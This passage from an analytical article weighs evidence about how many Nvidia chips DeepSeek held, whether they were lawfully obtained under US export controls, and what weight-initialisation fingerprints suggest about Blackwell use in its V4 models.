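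Undelivered orders probably explain much of the difference in the number of chips. The US government began requiring licences for H20s less than three months after the SemiAnalysis post, so some of the orders may never have reached DeepSeek. But even without the 30,000 H20s, the estimate would fall only from 24,500 H100-equivalents to 20,000, still more than twice what the transcript allows. The rest of the difference must come from the H100s and H800s.

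Some of those chips may have been High-Flyer's. SemiAnalysis counted a stock that the two companies shared, whereas Liang was describing DeepSeek to people who were buying a stake in it, so he had reason to count only DeepSeek's own machines. He also told the investors that DeepSeek had started out without much money or many chips, although High-Flyer owned 10,000 A100s at the time, which suggests that he may have been leaving out High-Flyer's chips. But this would explain the whole difference only if High-Flyer had kept more than 14,500 H100-equivalents for itself, well over half of the estimated Hopper stock. That seems a lot for a trading firm that also had the A100s.

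DeepSeek could also have rented GPUs in January 2025 and given them up by 2026, since "access to" could cover machines it never owned. But Liang says that DeepSeek built all of its own clusters, and Patel and colleagues themselves wrote that the company mostly ran its own data centres. Liang also described the company's *total* computing power in 2025 as small, which would be odd if it had been renting thousands of H100s.

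Liang also had reasons to give a low number. He was asking for money to buy chips, and his pitch was that DeepSeek had come within 12 to 18 months of the leading American companies with about a twentieth of their computing power. A lower chip count made that pitch more impressive. He seems to play down his resources in the transcript. His claim that he started without much money is hard to reconcile with his statement in 2024 that money had never been a problem.

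But Liang would have taken a risk by understating DeepSeek's chip count by more than half to investors who might later ask to see the accounts. He was also contributing two-fifths of the round himself. The meeting was private, and the host asked the investors not to pass on sensitive figures, including the number of chips. Liang even said DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant" chips, which suggests he wasn't choosing his words about hardware with outsiders in mind.

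SemiAnalysis may also have overestimated the H100s and H800s, though its post still gives the 50,000 figure. If DeepSeek had none of the 10,000 H100s and few of the H20s, the estimate would fall to about 10,000 H800s, roughly the most that the transcript allows. No public evidence shows that the mistake was in the H100s rather than the H800s. It seems most likely that SemiAnalysis counted some H20s before they arrived, included some chips that High-Flyer used, and overestimated the number of H100s or H800s.

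A stock-market listing could settle much of this, because a prospectus would normally show what DeepSeek had spent on servers and in which years.

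## Were the chips obtained lawfully, and did the controls bind?

DeepSeek could have bought about four-fifths of the estimated 50,000 Hoppers lawfully. How it got the other fifth, the H100s, would need explaining, but nobody has publicly proved that it had them. The evidence that DeepSeek had restricted chips is much stronger for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, which hardly came up in the arguments of early 2025. Even so, Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that he couldn't get enough chips, which was probably true.

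### The estimated stock and the law

Whether Nvidia exported the H800s and H20s lawfully depends on when it shipped them. It could lawfully send H800s to China until October 2023. It could send H20s without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the US government told it that H20s needed one. Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April. Any of the 30,000 H20s that it had not shipped by 9 April would have needed a licence.

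Exporting H100s to China always required a licence. Ten thousand of them in a Chinese data centre would almost certainly mean someone had shipped them there illegally, though not necessarily DeepSeek, which could have bought them from a reseller. In the free part of its post, SemiAnalysis doesn't explain how DeepSeek got its H100s or where they were.

If they were abroad and DeepSeek rented them, there may have been no offence at all. Chinese companies could generally use restricted chips remotely as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

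In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, and that the company had "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia" to get round the controls, according to the version in Taipei Times (2025). Nvidia denied the part about H100s, saying its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since the official meant chips DeepSeek could use and Nvidia meant chips DeepSeek had used. Neither side published its evidence. "Large volumes" could mean 10,000 or a very different number. The official also spoke almost five months after the SemiAnalysis post, so the official's statement may not be independent support for the estimate.

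Nvidia's internal records also suggest that DeepSeek used H800s. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that, in records John Moolenaar cited in January 2026, Nvidia credited R1's performance to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. Nvidia's staff presumably didn't write these records for the public. But they knew only what DeepSeek showed them, and a company with smuggled H100s would be very unlikely to ask Nvidia for help with those chips.

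### The Blackwell allegations

Later accusations were about Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never been free to sell to China without a licence. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, cited anonymous sources in reporting that smugglers had supplied them to DeepSeek for a model it was developing. According to Bloomberg's summary of the allegations, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), data centres in countries where the sale was legal installed the chips, server companies inspected them there, and the equipment was then dismantled and shipped to China.

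In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official made a similar claim. The official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the American chips and, Virginia Business reported, to say it had used Huawei's. The official wouldn't explain how the government knew this, and Nvidia declined to comment, according to Deccan Herald.

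The accounts agree, but they could have come from the same people. Until November 2026, outsiders had no way of checking either of them.

### Traces of Blackwell in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek publishes the weights, or parameters, of its models. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which analyzes published weights from several Chinese companies. The analysis relies on traces of the values the weights had before training.

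Software computes those random-looking starting values from a number called a seed. The same seed on the same hardware gives the same values. A GPU generates them on many threads at once, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has, so the same seed produces a different pattern on a chip with a different number of cores. The H800 has 132 cores, the B200 and B300 versions of Blackwell have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 versions have 152.

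Training changes a model's weights but leaves a faint trace of their starting values. DePue's group searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and hardware layout for the one whose starting values best matched the published weights. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, points out that the whole finding depends on the thread count recovered this way.

With so many attempts, some combinations will match by accident. The group measured matches in sigma, which is how far a result falls from ordinary random variation, and expected the best accidental match to reach about 8. For N independent attempts, the largest is roughly √(2 ln N), or 7.7 here. The strongest matches for the six models that the test classified as Blackwell, including both versions of DeepSeek's V4, ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, too high for chance to be a plausible explanation.

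| DeepSeek model | Released | Chip that generated the starting values | Estimated GPUs in the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | Hopper | 2,000–2,500 |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | Blackwell (B200 or B300) | 1,000–1,500 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | Blackwell (GB200 or GB300) | 2,000–2,500 |

The group also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. They reproduced the V4-Flash match on a physical Blackwell chip. The only alternative they found was specially configured AMD hardware, which also needs a US licence for export to China. They ruled that out for V4-Flash and thought it very unlikely for V4-Pro.

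The cluster sizes are much less certain. The group estimated each model's total training computation and divided it by what one GPU could do in a run of a few months at 35 percent of its peak speed. For V3, this gave a range that starts just below the 2,048 GPUs DeepSeek disclosed. But the full range is 750 to 6,000 GPUs for V4-Pro and 250 to 4,500 for V4-Flash.

This method can't settle the dispute about the H100s, because the H800, the standard H100 and the H200 all leave the same trace. V3 would show a Hopper trace whether DeepSeek had trained it on lawful H800s or smuggled H100s. The traces also don't prove that the chip that generated V4's starting values was used for the training, although that is the natural assumption. They don't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law.

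Legality depends mostly on where the chips were and who owned them. The US has not reported licensing any Blackwell exports to China, so Blackwells in Inner Mongolia would mean someone had broken the rules. Renting the same chips in Malaysia would generally have been legal.

Liang's own account makes the innocent explanation harder to believe. In the leaked transcript he says that DeepSeek built all of its clusters. If that included the Blackwells, DeepSeek didn't rent them. Owning them in another country wouldn't have avoided the controls, because the rules also applied to Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

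A Blackwell chip has about two and a half times the peak computing power of an H100, so the two V4 clusters would come to about 7,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. The transcript implies that DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 in total before the spring of 2026, which would leave little or no room for its H800s. The clusters may have been smaller than the best estimates, DeepSeek may have rented some of the chips after all, or Liang may have left some out of his count.

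Liang's reported remark that DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant" chips adds little evidence. It comes from the unauthenticated transcript and does not appear in the English selection of questions and answers that Momentum Works published. The remark also doesn't establish that DeepSeek had bought any such chips, and it is unclear from the word "noncompliant" alone whose rules he meant.

DeepSeek very probably used Blackwell chips for V4, and more likely than not got at least some of them in breach of US rules. That makes its earlier use of smuggled H100s a little easier to believe. But V4 came out more than a year after the SemiAnalysis estimate, and DeepSeek may have started buying restricted chips only when it could no longer get enough lawful ones.

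### How many restricted chips reached China

Wider evidence suggests that DeepSeek could easily have found a seller. Erich Grunewald, who writes about chip smuggling, estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably made up almost half of China's AI computing power. Remote access was mostly legal, so citing this figure as a measure of smuggling overstates what he found.

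One of Grunewald's main examples is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and others. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company, it couldn't find about 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald says the evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips is thinner than the evidence that it rented them out.

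On 4 December 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). That would be roughly 750,000 to 1 million GPUs, depending on the generation. As with the estimate of 50,000 Hoppers, only subscribers can see the full data, but this time the free part of the article includes some of the reasoning.

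The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server sent through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The ratio shows that a lot of equipment reaches China indirectly, but not that the equipment is restricted, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers.

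Prices are better evidence. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues concluded that many of them must contain AI chips, and estimated that the suspicious trade was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026.

A server with eight H200s could also cost about $400,000, and Nvidia has been able to sell H200s to China under licence since early 2026. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of the chips have arrived, which would fill 5,000 servers worth about $2 billion. Even if all of them came through Southeast Asia, most of the $11 billion would remain unexplained.

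More importantly, the trade figures fall far short of 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 GPUs, which would need less than half a gigawatt, including cooling and networking. The rest of the claim has to come from earlier years, other routes or SemiAnalysis's private sources. The public data suggest that large-scale smuggling in 2026 is likely, but they don't confirm the total.

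### Why DeepSeek was still short of chips

In 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, an edited version of the transcript, Liang said that DeepSeek would struggle to spend the money it was raising because there weren't enough chips for sale and prices were high. He said he would consider it a superb performance if his purchasing department managed to spend 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) that year.

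The remark is more believable because telling investors that their money will be hard to spend is not an obvious way to attract them. He also said that DeepSeek chooses the size of the models it trains based on what its chips can handle, and that a lack of computing power stopped it from going further.

He attributed the gap with the United States to the difficulty of buying chips in China and to lower investment by Chinese companies. Export controls directly explain only the first reason. DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026, so some of its earlier shortage was its own choice.

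Huawei's chips gave DeepSeek only limited help. The opening summary in Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), a copy of the transcript, mentions 16,000 Huawei 950 chips for DeepSeek and lists production capacity as the only remaining bottleneck for Chinese chips. By Liang's conversion, those chips are equivalent to about 4,000 Blackwells. That is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or half of what he said DeepSeek had in May.

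DeepSeek could easily have had a real chip shortage despite large-scale smuggling, because it is small. Its 20,000 H100-equivalents would need about 30 megawatts if they were all H100s, which is 2 percent of the 1.5 gigawatts of chips that SemiAnalysis says leaked into China. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance were also competing for the same chips with much more money.

Export controls can also reduce the total supply even when some chips get past them. The roughly 1.3 million H20s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered by early 2025 have the computing power of nearly 200,000 H100s. The 40,000 licensed H200s that Grunewald counts have about a fifth as much. Smuggling and remote access filled part of the gap, but smuggled chips involve middlemen, delays and unreliable resupply.

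But DeepSeek could still get chips, since it could hope to spend $3 billion on them in a year. At roughly $70,000 per Blackwell GPU, the price Unemployment Labs used, that would buy about 43,000 GPUs, or around 100,000 H100-equivalents, five times DeepSeek's stock in May 2026. Chinese buyers would probably pay more and get fewer. The controls seem to have made DeepSeek's growth slower and more expensive without stopping it.

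### The rules since 19 November 2026

All Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips now need a licence for export to China. The US began granting licences for the H20 in August 2025, and since January 2026 it has had a policy for reviewing applications for chips up to the level of the H200. Until recently, the largest remaining gap was remote access. An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

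Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre outside the US that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak teraflops multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. For Blackwells it is 300 to 330, so a cluster of the size estimated for V4-Pro would exceed it several times over.

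The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the US. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. But according to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the US and use them from abroad.

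The rule could also reopen the question of what was lawful before it. BIS included statements, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. If the government took a strict view of those statements, it would be less clear that DeepSeek could lawfully have rented the H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate abroad in 2024.
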